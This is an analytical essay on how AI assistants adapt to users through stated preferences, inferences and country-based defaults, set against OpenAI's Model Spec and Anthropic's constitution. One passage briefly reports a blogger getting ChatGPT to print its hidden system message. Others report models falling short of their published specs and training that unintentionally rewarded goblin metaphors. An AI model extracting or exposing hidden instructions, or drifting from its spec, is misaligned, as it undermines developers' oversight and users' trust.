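# Individual stated preferences and group-based defaults in adaptive AI assistants

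## Three ways an assistant can adapt to its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and give advice to people in most countries. These people differ in whether they want a recommendation or only the considerations. They also differ in whether they want an assistant to talk as a neighbour would, and some use one to get away from that. Developers therefore make their assistants adapt to users, which is known as personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of advice conversations, defines personalisation as a process by which a system adapts its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user.

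An assistant can adapt to a user based on what she has asked for, what it can guess from talking to her, or what is common among people of her country or group. The three often match. When they differ, someone has to decide which to use, and that decision depends partly on how each one works.

### How information about a user reaches the model

A language model produces text by continuing its input. Training sets the model's parameters, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. So the model can treat one user differently from another only if its input contains information about that user.

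The model's input is a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for messages from a business that has built an application on the model, and "user" for what the person types. The role also sets an instruction's authority level, which determines whether another instruction can override it. Users typically see only their own messages and the assistant's replies, and may not know that others exist.

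In much personalisation, software writes a few lines about the user into those unseen messages. Akbulut and colleagues did this openly in a study of 992 participants, all of whom filled in a long questionnaire. For one group, a model turned the answers into a prose description, which the researchers placed in the system message. A score of 4 out of 5 on one scale, for example, became "often stays on task". For another group, the system message instead contained a summary of the previous days' conversations, which the researchers rewrote every evening.

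ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can also use custom instructions, in which the user writes what the assistant should know and how it should respond. In 2025, a security blogger got ChatGPT to print its system message. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes separate sections for stored memories, the user's apparent preferences about responses, and data about how the person uses the product. The printouts sometimes put an item under the wrong heading, so they are better evidence of the system message's general layout than of its exact contents.

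An assistant can adapt to a user's location without the user typing it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make the estimate wrong.

A company can also train the model itself for a particular country, so the input doesn't need to mention the user's nationality. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI adapts its model to local markets through post-training, which is further training of a finished model, because retraining from scratch would cost too much.

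### Preferences and defaults

A stated preference is a user's wish about the assistant's behaviour, expressed in words or through a setting. If the product stores the preference and applies it to later conversations, it becomes a standing instruction. In describing its 2026 memory system, OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and can expect the assistant to respect that in later chats.

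An inferred preference is the assistant's guess, based on the conversation or stored history, about what a user wants but has not stated. The user may not realize she gave the assistant any basis for the guess.

A group default is starting behaviour that the assistant adopts because the user belongs, or seems to belong, to a country, region or demographic group. A general default is starting behaviour that is the same for everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" for cases where neither user nor developer has specified a preference. That description fits both kinds, but a group default also takes the user's known or apparent group into account.

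A person who types "I am from India" is stating a fact about herself, not a wish about how the assistant should behave, though the two are sometimes confused. If the assistant changes its advice based only on that fact, it is applying a group default.

The group default has a long history in computing, where it has been called a stereotype. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) proposed stereotypes as a way for a program to build a model of an individual from little information. A few observations quickly give the program many plausible assumptions about the person, which must be provisional so that a specific observation about that person can replace them. The general default also has a history in computing. Designers had traditionally built their systems around one typical user, and *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) argued that people often vary too much for that to be enough.

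The sources also differ in how much effort they require from the user and when they become useful. A group default based on country works from the first message and requires no effort from the user. Inference needs some conversation first, although an assistant with memory can use its guesses from the start of the next one. A stated preference is available as soon as the user provides it, which takes seconds for a sentence in a settings box but much longer for a detailed questionnaire. The one Akbulut and colleagues used took a median of 26 minutes, and they paid people 20 dollars an hour to fill it in. Few users of a free product will do that without pay, and those who do will still leave out whatever did not occur to them.

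### A job offer abroad

Suppose a woman lives in a country where surveys show strong deference to parents. She has been offered a job abroad, her parents oppose it, and she asks an assistant whether she should take it. She doesn't say what she wants.

Under a general default, she gets the reply anyone would get. It might set out what the job offers, what her parents may be worried about and what she could reverse later, and then ask what matters most to her. *CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of how models choose between culturally different answers to the same problem, recommends a similar approach, in which the model offers several options, states the trade-offs and labels the values behind each option.

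Under a group default, the assistant assumes, based on her country, that her parents' agreement matters a great deal. It therefore suggests ways to win them over, a relative who might speak for her, or a shorter contract as a compromise. This may be the most useful reply if she is like most of her compatriots, but if she made up her mind weeks ago, it repeats what she has already heard from her family.

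An assistant that infers preferences looks at what else the user has written. Last month she asked about rents in the foreign city and about visa rules, so the assistant guesses that she leans towards going and helps her plan the move. The guess is reasonable but could easily be wrong, because people also look up rents to convince themselves that a move is impossible.

A stated preference leaves the assistant less to guess. The user may have a standing instruction, such as "on family matters, give me both sides and don't tell me what to do", which the assistant follows. Or she may add to her question that she will not go without her parents' blessing and wants help asking for it. Her preference is still her own if it matches the custom of her country. Some stated preferences don't help with the question at hand. For example, the assistant can't infer from an instruction to keep answers short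 how much weight she gives her parents' wishes.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas like this one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support. In another, a student wants to leave a degree that the parents chose and went into debt for. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average was 4.23 when the question was in English and named no country. When "I am from" and a country's name were added after the question, the average across nine countries was 3.71. It was 3.05 for India, near the midpoint, and 4.40 for Germany, slightly above the average with no country named.

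These models' general default therefore already favors one side of the woman's question. *CCD-Bench* similarly found that models offered several legitimate answers tended to pick those typical of Nordic and Germanic cultures. Jeripity Venkata's figures also suggest that a group default can operate even if no company designed it, since a single sentence about nationality changed the advice.

The numbers are rough because the baseline comes from thirty replies and the scoring models received the country's name with each reply, which may have influenced their scores. Jeripity Venkata also compares the advice with the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys on values, and concludes that the models giving the advice treat Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese respondents are. That comparison deserves less trust than the shift between prompts, because several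 of its national averages are at the exact end of their scale, which could happen only if every respondent in the country had given the same extreme answer.

### Local facts and local values

Localisation means adapting an assistant to a place, and the word covers two rather different activities. If the woman asks which number to call for an ambulance, how much notice her employment contract requires, or how far her new flat is from the office in units she can picture, the right answer depends on where she is, not on what she or her neighbours believe. DuckDuckGo localises in this sense. Its Duck.ai service, which passes questions on to other companies' models, sends those models the date, the user's time zone and her region's unit system. It shares an approximate city only if she switches that on. Mistakes in this kind of localisation are plainly factual, and she can correct them in a sentence.

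Localisation of values means that the assistant takes the norms of a place as the starting point for its advice. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) includes both activities in one definition: an assistant should speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". Under the same document, localisation may affect language or tone but cannot change the substance or balance of facts. This limit works well for a question about history but is harder to apply to the woman with the job offer, because her question is mostly about how much weight to give her parents' wishes, which facts cannot settle.

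The dispute over group defaults is mostly about values, partly because people in a country share an emergency number but not a view of filial duty. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites an argument by the psychologists Fischer and Schwartz that values vary much more within countries than between them. The greater this within-group variation, the less an assistant can infer about a person from their country.

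A country's values could be inferred from survey averages or defined by its government. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing Semafor's report, described a planned version of ChatGPT that would fit Emirati law and societal values. One person involved reportedly wanted it to take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the standard version there too, which would leave residents some choice.

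Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose the woman's country has a law that obliges adult children to support their parents. She needs to know about it whether or not she agrees with it. She may also want to know how relatives are likely to react if she goes, and an assistant can describe that custom accurately without treating it as a reason for her to stay. The assistant can report local values as facts, but it makes a mistake if it assumes that she holds them.

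### Criteria for comparison

Autonomy has two senses here that are easily confused. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool according to their needs, which means giving them control over the assistant. Jeripity Venkata scores replies for autonomy by whether their advice favours personal choice over obligation. An assistant that urges every user to put personal choice first would do well by the second standard but could do badly by the first, since some users want help in doing what their families expect. The comparison depends on whether the user controls how the assistant treats her and still makes the decisions about her own life.

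Accuracy for the individual means how closely the adaptation fits this user rather than people like her. An adaptation can fit a group well on average and still fit one of its members poorly. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which tests whether models can predict national survey answers, warns that even a country forecast that is accurate on average should not be used to stereotype people from that country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that describing users by their demographics improves the fit to the group average but captures less of what distinguishes each person.

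There is a trade-off between user effort and coverage, which is the share of users, and of their questions, for which a source gives the assistant any useful information. Country data covers nearly everyone and takes no effort, while stated preferences cover only the users who state them, and only on the subjects they thought of. A method that is excellent for the few who open the settings page may do nothing for the rest, which is the best practical argument for having group defaults.

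Privacy depends on what the product must collect and keep. A default based on country requires only an estimate of the user's country, which is not very sensitive. A default based on religion or social class would probably fit the user better, but the product would have to record far more sensitive data. Inferring preferences across conversations requires a stored history. With a stated preference, the user chooses what to disclose.

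The remaining criterion is whether the woman with the job offer can see and correct the adaptation. Custom instructions are easy to check because she wrote them. Memory is harder to check because, although ChatGPT can list sources beneath a personalised reply, OpenAI warns on its memory page that the list may not show every factor. The option to stop mentioning a remembered item also does not delete the chat or file it came from. A group default can be even harder to notice, because she would suspect one only if she knew that someone abroad would have had a different answer to an identically worded question.

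## What published model specifications say about user autonomy and personalisation

The woman with the job offer can read the rules developers want their models to follow when using the system message, although she cannot see what software has written about her there. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a document it calls a constitution. Both are model specifications, documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave and that the company also uses to train them. Their implications for a regional default must be inferred, mostly from general rules about whose instructions count.

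### OpenAI's five authority levels

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five authority levels. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones, and when two instructions are at the same level, the later one applies.

| Level | Who can write instructions at this level | What can displace them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies | Nothing |
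| System | OpenAI, in the *Model Spec*, its policies or a system message | Root rules; a system message can also replace a system-level rule |
| Developer | The business that built the application; OpenAI adds some defaults | Root and system instructions; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| User | The person typing; OpenAI adds some defaults | Anything higher; users and developers can replace the defaults, but only explicitly |
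| Guideline | OpenAI, only in the *Model Spec* | Any higher instruction, and also context, background knowledge or user history |

Instructions that the assistant finds on a web page or in an email have no authority by default.

A user can override a default explicitly by asking for something else, such as by telling the assistant to argue only one side of a question. Context or user history can also override a guideline implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing. A user-level default, however, stays in place until somebody explicitly asks for a change.

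OpenAI specifies such defaults because it argues that a model cannot practically derive them from broad aims in the middle of a conversation, and that its behaviour would be harder to predict if it did. It puts as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to give users power and avoid paternalism.

The reason for allowing implicit overrides is sensible, but an implicit override is also a guess. If the assistant drops a guideline because of something in the user's history, the user may never learn that the guideline existed or which remark led the assistant to drop it. The assistant could also base the override on the user's country. Users can therefore change the assistant's behaviour most easily at the guideline level, but that is also where the assistant can most easily apply a group default nobody asked for.

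### One regional default at two levels

Suppose OpenAI added a guideline to the *Model Spec* that, for users in the woman's country, advice on family matters should start from the assumption that parents' agreement is important. If she then typed "I've made up my mind, leave my parents out of it", her instruction would override the guideline. Even without that instruction, her earlier questions about rents and visas might override it if they suggested that she had already decided.

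If OpenAI put the same words into a system message for every account in her country, they would have system-level authority, while her request would have user-level authority. On a plain reading of the ranking, the default would override her request. The result would change only because OpenAI wrote the default in a different place, and she sees neither place while typing.

The company could reduce this problem by wording the default differently. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and whoever wrote that system message probably didn't mean to stop an adult woman from setting her parents' views aside. A model that reasons this way might follow her preference, but she depends on how it interprets the message. A company that wants users to be able to override a regional default can easily add "unless the user indicates otherwise",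 so that the model doesn't have to infer this.

The same problem arises in applications that other businesses build on OpenAI's models. A family-counselling service could put the assumption about parents into a developer message, which also outranks the user. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market, but competition is a weak safeguard against a rule that users don't notice.

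The printouts from 2025 suggest that ChatGPT's software has placed memories and apparent preferences in the system message, which ranks highest in the conversation. A model that looked only at the message's role would let a stored guess about the user outrank what she has just typed. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, an AI-assisted German article on the latest Model Spec, OpenAI now says that a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. This rule should resolve the conflict if the model gives a guess about the user no more authority than the user herself has, wherever the software stores it.

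The rule does not block a regional default in a system message, though, because that default is an explicit instruction. If anything, the rule strengthens the default, since the woman's questions about rents and visas could no longer override it.

### OpenAI's limit on localisation

OpenAI has committed that in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, customisation, personalisation and localisation will never override a principle above guideline level. A version for one country may therefore change tone, length or anything else that OpenAI treats as a guideline, but it may not drop a user-level principle because local people would prefer the answers that way.

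The commitment protects the principles in the *Model Spec*, but the woman's request to leave her parents out of it is a user-level instruction, not one of those principles. A system message that overrode her request might therefore breach no particular principle above guideline level. She could appeal to OpenAI's general aim of maximising users' autonomy, but that aim appears in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and which has no authority level. OpenAI also promises never to let its models be used for "undermining human autonomy", but it lists that beside manipulation and large-scale exclusion, so it presumably means something more serious than unwanted advice about parents.

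As an exception, localisation may override a principle above guideline level where local law requires it. A law against criticising the head of state, for example, could change how ChatGPT answers a question about him. OpenAI's red lines on human rights still apply in every deployment. The company also promises transparency when it adapts behaviour in significant ways, whether through system messages or because of local law, especially when the changes could affect people's fundamental rights. This disclosure would help a user in the Emirates know that her answer differs from the one she would get in France, but it would not give her access to that answer.

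OpenAI encourages, but does not require, outside developers to follow the commitment. It reasons that the rule may not suit every application and that users can always turn to a transparent product from OpenAI itself. This fallback works as long as that product is available in the user's country and OpenAI has limited local changes to it.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they must understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

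Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This concerns users' control over their own decisions, whereas the 2025 aim of letting them customise the tool concerned their control over the assistant, so OpenAI now has a stated position on both senses of autonomy. A reply that follows all of the woman's formatting wishes and then nudges her towards the job would respect her control over the assistant but neglect her control over her own decision.

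Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new text with the old and quotes OpenAI's passage on how far a model should infer what users want. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, for example before they send an angry email, without treating its prediction of their eventual choice as a choice they have already made. OpenAI is writing about predictions of what an individual would want on reflection, but the argument applies more strongly to a group default, which predicts what a user wants from much less information about that user.

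Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles are unchanged and that the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions, is "fundamentally unchanged". Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and context can still displace guidelines. In 2025 the commitment on localisation was listed under red-line principles, so on his account it should still hold. This is one reader's comparison, and he was looking for what seemed new and important. An earlier update, in August 2026, mainly concerned other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

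#### Considering context carefully

The section of the revision most directly relevant to personalisation, "Consider context carefully", covers what a model may do with earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen quotes its starting point, that the model should not use context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that it would reach the wrong audience.

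Several of the rules separate things that memory systems easily mix up. A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it must not claim to have stored or deleted something unless it knows it has. When a point is unclear or sensitive, or the action would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. If the user asks how it used context, it must answer completely and accurately.

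OpenAI also wants the model to respect the context in which a user shared information. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports the example of a user who once told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and now wants help writing to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The draft may mention dietary restrictions but must not mention the pregnancy. Applying a lasting instruction also requires judgment, and OpenAI gives the example of a user who has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse.

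Clubic also reports a demanding standard for all personalisation: users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without it. This is very hard for a group default to meet, because users can seldom tell that one is being applied.

#### Style and social norms

OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it did so because the way a model responds should adapt to each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and individual differences. Evidence of those preferences comes from the user's comments and context.

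This reasoning refers to culture but does not quite support group defaults. Culture helps explain why people differ, and the model learns how a particular person differs by reading what she writes. But "context" is a broad word, and if it includes her location, a model could adopt the usual manner of her country before she has expressed any preference. For style, this is mostly harmless, since a user who finds the assistant too formal can say so.

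Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut more than stylistic preferences, since the older version had separate user-level sections asking the model to love humanity and to be curious. His objection also matters for localisation, because the commitment protects only what is above guideline level. A local version no longer has to respect anything OpenAI removes from there.

The revision adds a default on following relevant social norms. Depending on how it is interpreted, this could be the most important addition for this subject or require little more than politeness. If the woman asks for help with a letter to her future employer, the norms for business letters in that country are plainly relevant. If she asks whether to go at all, the model could follow the norm of deference to parents in its advice or only tell her about it. The value of human agency suggests that it should tell her about the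 norm and leave the choice to her.

### A political identity, a remembered priority and an allergy

OpenAI illustrates its rules with short conversations, marking some replies as good and others as bad. Three of these conversations show how much a model may build on something it knows about a user.

In one example, a user has said in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat. He later asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good reply describes what the decision does and gives the arguments of both supporters and critics. The bad reply opens by blaming the court's conservative majority. Mowshowitz agrees with this assessment, since calling oneself a Democrat is not a request for biased coverage.

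The example follows the rule that a model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks people want to hear. The user can still explicitly override this default by asking for partisan coverage. His earlier remark, like "I am from India", only states a fact about himself.

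When a user wants help comparing job offers, the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. This differs from the case of the Democrat, who also said something about himself in an earlier conversation, because the model can summarise a court ruling completely without knowing who will read it, but can't usefully rank job offers without knowing what matters to the user. The model also shows the user that it is relying on a remembered priority, whereas the user who gets the bad reply about the court can't tell that his politics shaped the summary.

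In the allergy example, a user asks the model to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it costs less than 20 dollars. He never told the model about his severe peanut allergy, but it can see his note about it on an old order confirmation from another restaurant. OpenAI considers it bad for the model to ignore the allergy when ordering, or to add a note about it without asking. In the good reply, the model finds a restaurant, mentions the earlier order and asks whether to add a note this time.

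The email is evidence about the user, though it has no authority as an instruction. He gave the information to one restaurant, and whether to share it with another is his decision. The note might also have been for a guest. Asking him takes a few seconds, a small burden compared with an allergic reaction. Because the section has user-level authority, Mowshowitz concludes that the user could tell the model to behave in either of the ways OpenAI calls bad. Mowshowitz also finds the example strange, because pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it.

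### Are the examples too easy?

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't show the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. In the allergy example, the danger to health, the minor inconvenience of a question and the privacy of the information all favour asking, so the example doesn't show what the model should do when those reasons conflict.

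If the woman with the job offer once told the assistant that she wanted predictable hours, the example about job offers covers her case almost exactly. The assistant can note that the foreign job has irregular shifts, remind her of what she said, and ask whether that still matters to her.

Suppose instead that she wrote "family comes first for me" last spring, while deciding where to spend a holiday. This could be a remembered priority, which the assistant may use openly, or a statement about the kind of person she is, like the Democrat's, which shouldn't influence the answer. Because she wrote it about a holiday, the rule against turning one-off requests into lasting preferences is also a reason for caution. Together, the examples suggest, though only indirectly, that the assistant should mention the remark and ask whether it applies here.

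They no longer help when the assistant knows only her country. It could still state its assumption, by writing that many people there would want their parents' agreement and that its advice starts from that. Such a reply meets the conditions of the job-offer example, because she can see the assumption and correct it, but it may also annoy her a good deal. The Democrat example counts against the reply if the advice is treated as a contested question that calls for objectivity, but advice to one person about her own life is not obviously like a report on a court ruling. The default on social norms might favour the reply, though the value of human agency might not.

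The criticism therefore holds for group defaults. OpenAI's examples show that a model should use personal information openly and give the user a chance to object, but they don't settle whether group membership is good enough evidence to use in the first place. Easy examples still have some value. A model that gets the pad thai example wrong is unlikely to do better on filial duty. Showing assumptions also helps in hard cases because the user can correct a bad guess in one sentence, although the model still needs some other basis for choosing its first guess.

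### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic approaches the same problems with fewer fixed ranks. The January 2026 version of its constitution mostly describes the judgment and character the company hopes Claude will have, and includes only a short list of absolute rules. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the gap. His earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes OpenAI's document as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance.

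Anthropic sets the limits on how Claude's defaults can be changed. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust the defaults within those limits, and users can make further changes within what the operator allows. A user can ask for blunt feedback or coarse language. She can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about personal troubles, provided there are no signs of risk. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not make it work against users' basic interests.

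This resembles OpenAI's ordering, and a regional default from an operator would raise a similar difficulty. The operator might have a good business reason for the default, and Claude would normally follow it. If the woman then said that she wanted her parents left out, Claude would have to judge whether the operator had meant to rule that out and whether keeping to the default would work against her. She might well get a more sensible answer than a strict ranking would give, but she would find it harder to predict.

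Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including choices Claude would not make itself. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude should generally lean towards letting that person decide. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and against drawing unfounded conclusions about a user's age from indirect signs. The same caution seems to apply to inferring someone's values from a place name alone, but that extends a warning written about age.

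The constitution also asks for pluralism. It says Claude should be a presence that people of many traditions would have reason to welcome, help them on their own terms, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Supporters of group defaults can reasonably cite this, because an assistant that gives everyone the same individualist advice would make the world a little more uniform. The models in Jeripity Venkata's test tended to give such advice when the question named no country. But a national default also overlooks diversity, because it treats the people of one country as though they agreed. Neither practice fits very well with helping people on their own terms when the assistant could ask the woman how much her parents' view matters to her.

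### How well models follow these texts

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company said the same about the October 2026 version. The company says it is exploring new training methods to help models learn the principles. ChatGPT may therefore not yet follow the new rules on memory.

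OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that the company's models followed the spec's principles better than its best system of May 2024 had, but that there was still "significant room for growth". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite of tests for how well models follow the document, covering both conflicting instructions and default behaviour. The suite appeared in March 2026, seven months before the section "Consider context carefully", so its original tests could not have been written for that section. The suite is useful for tracking progress, but it is less persuasive as an audit because OpenAI is testing its own models against its own text.

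*SpecEval* (2025) is an automated audit by outside researchers that breaks developers' specifications into single statements, generates prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the answers. Its main check is whether a developer's model satisfies that developer's specification, as judged by another of the developer's models. This test is lenient, because the judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging. The audit still found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements. That result covers many kinds of behaviour and predates the current rules, so it can't be read as a failure rate for personalisation, but it gives some reason to doubt that models reliably follow published principles.

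Another of OpenAI's measurements is more relevant to the case of the Democrat. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts a reply as biased if it emphasises one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one side. The bad reply about the Supreme Court would be biased by this definition. But to learn whether the user's politics caused the slant, a tester has to ask the same question with and without the earlier remark in memory and compare the answers.

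Jeripity Venkata's comparison was similar but used nationality instead of party. Naming a country made the advice less individualist on average, and an OpenAI model was among those tested. The test came before the October revision and concerned personal dilemmas, which OpenAI's rule on objectivity may not have been meant to cover, so it doesn't prove a breach. But the models gave more collectivist advice even though none of the people in the prompts had asked for it.

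## Preferences that users set themselves

A user who doesn't want her nationality to shape the advice she gets can tell the assistant so. If she says it in a conversation, she may have to repeat it in the next one. Putting it in the product's settings makes it a standing instruction, which is convenient but can cause trouble later if she forgets about it.

### The controls on offer

ChatGPT has four controls of this kind, all under "Personalization" in its settings. A personality is a ready-made style that the user picks from a menu. OpenAI currently offers a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes characteristics, which let the user ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. Custom instructions are free text. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* gives the limit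 as 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the other plans.

The last control lets users view and manage saved memories. OpenAI recommends using memory for things that recur, such as the user's role or usual projects, and advises against saving details that won't matter later. A memory such as "has two children" is a fact about the user, not a standing instruction.

| Control in ChatGPT | What the user does | Where it applies |
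|---|---|---|
| Personality | Picks one style from a menu | All chats, including existing ones |
| Characteristics | Asks for more or less of a trait | The current chat and new ones |
| Custom instructions | Writes free text | Future conversations |
| Saved memories | Reviews and manages what ChatGPT has stored | Later conversations |

Other companies offer similar controls. Google's Gemini has a "personal context" feature, which Akbulut and colleagues mention alongside ChatGPT's custom instructions. Mistral's *Set custom instructions* explains that users of its Work product choose a tone and write a short profile, which applies to new tasks but not existing ones. Mistral also recommends the feature to teams that want everyone's answers to follow the same conventions. In that case, the text may express the employer's preference rather than the user's.

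OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's personalities suggest that they affect slightly more than how it communicates, although OpenAI says that is all they change. Friendly brings out trade-offs and aims to help users make their own decisions, while Candid points out risks and gives clear next steps. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether she is overthinking an unanswered message. With Candid, Friendly or Professional selected, ChatGPT tells her that she probably is, but with Efficient it tells her that she can't conclude anything without more data. The woman with the job offer might therefore be helped to weigh it herself or pushed towards a choice, depending on a setting that appears to be about tone.

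Some of these settings cover things a developer might otherwise decide by country. For example, in languages with formal and informal verb forms, the Professional preset uses the forms that suit a workplace, and users can choose it wherever they live.

### From the settings page to a reply

Suppose the woman types "On family matters, give me both sides and don't tell me what to do" into the custom instructions box, which allows 1,500 characters. When she saves it, the product stores the sentence with her account.

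A week later she opens a new chat and asks whether she should take the job abroad. Before the model responds, the software combines her question, her saved sentence and any text from the other controls into the model's input. A preset she picked with one click may add a whole paragraph. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of the text behind a retired preset called Nerdy, which told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to avoid self-seriousness.

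The model then has to work out whether the saved sentence applies. Her question mentions a job, so it could count as a career matter, but it also mentions her parents' opposition. If the model treats it as a family matter, it still has to decide what "both sides" means, which could be the case for going and the case for staying, or her view and her parents' view. Finally, it writes the reply without a recommendation.

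She can check the result by asking ChatGPT why it answered as it did, a test Cornelißen recommends because the Model Spec requires an honest explanation. A model's explanation of its own reasons may still be wrong. She can also switch customisation off, ask the question again in a new chat and compare the replies, although these vary somewhat even when the input is the same.

### Vague and misplaced instructions

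Short instructions leave a lot open to interpretation. A model could easily take "less warm" to mean "shorter". OpenAI seems to have anticipated this for its characteristics, because it specifies that a less warm reply should be just as long and complete. Custom instructions come without such notes, so users have to foresee misreadings themselves.

A clear instruction can also apply where it doesn't fit. If the woman writes that her father has chest pains and asks whether to call an ambulance, her question is literally a family matter, but a balanced account of both sides would be a terrible answer. OpenAI limits its presets for a similar reason. Someone who has chosen Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get plain code, and the tone of an email draft should suit the email, since the person who receives it didn't choose the preset.

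Standing permissions carry more risk because the model acts on them. Clubic reports an example from the new Model Spec in which a user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. One month the supplier's bank details change. The permission literally covers the payment, but fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by asking for this change, so the model has to stop and check.

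Training a model for one group's preference can also change the default for everyone else. While training a model for the Nerdy preset, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. In training samples without the Nerdy text, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. The effect was harmless in this case.

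### The lava cake

A standing instruction can also conflict with a later request. In the Model Spec's example, the user who wanted to be kept from ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a lava cake. According to Clubic, the model asks her once whether she wants to make an exception and places the order if she confirms. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it orders them without asking.

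Mowshowitz adds that the user can skip the question by asking for the cake "even though I told you not to". A user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, and this wording makes clear that she intends this.

Applying that rule mechanically would make the standing instruction worthless, because every order for sweets comes after it. The model therefore can't treat the request alone as a change of mind. "Order me a lava cake" could mean that she has decided to make an exception, or it could be the impulse she was worried about. The question lets her say which it is.

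The model doesn't need to question the cupcake order because the instruction was about impulses, and a parent buying for a class has presumably planned the purchase. Making this exception depends on understanding the instruction's purpose, which won't always be so obvious. If she orders two lava cakes and mentions that a friend is coming over, the model has no way to check whether the friend exists.

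### Tying oneself to the mast

Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's approach a valid option but thinks users should be able to set rules that they cannot override, or that are at least considerably harder to override. He describes this as "tie yourself to the mast", after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

There are good reasons for this. Someone who wants cake badly enough to order it will also type "yes", so the check mostly helps people who had forgotten their own rule, and they probably weren't the ones who needed help. Paternalism is also less of a worry than it seems, because the user made this decision herself and the model would only be enforcing it.

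However, a user who is locked out may have changed her mind for good reasons, and the model can't easily tell this from weakness. She may have written the rule a year ago, during a diet that her doctor has since ended, or she may have diabetes and need sugar quickly. A rule without exceptions would fail her then, but allowing exceptions may tempt her to claim one when she has no good reason.

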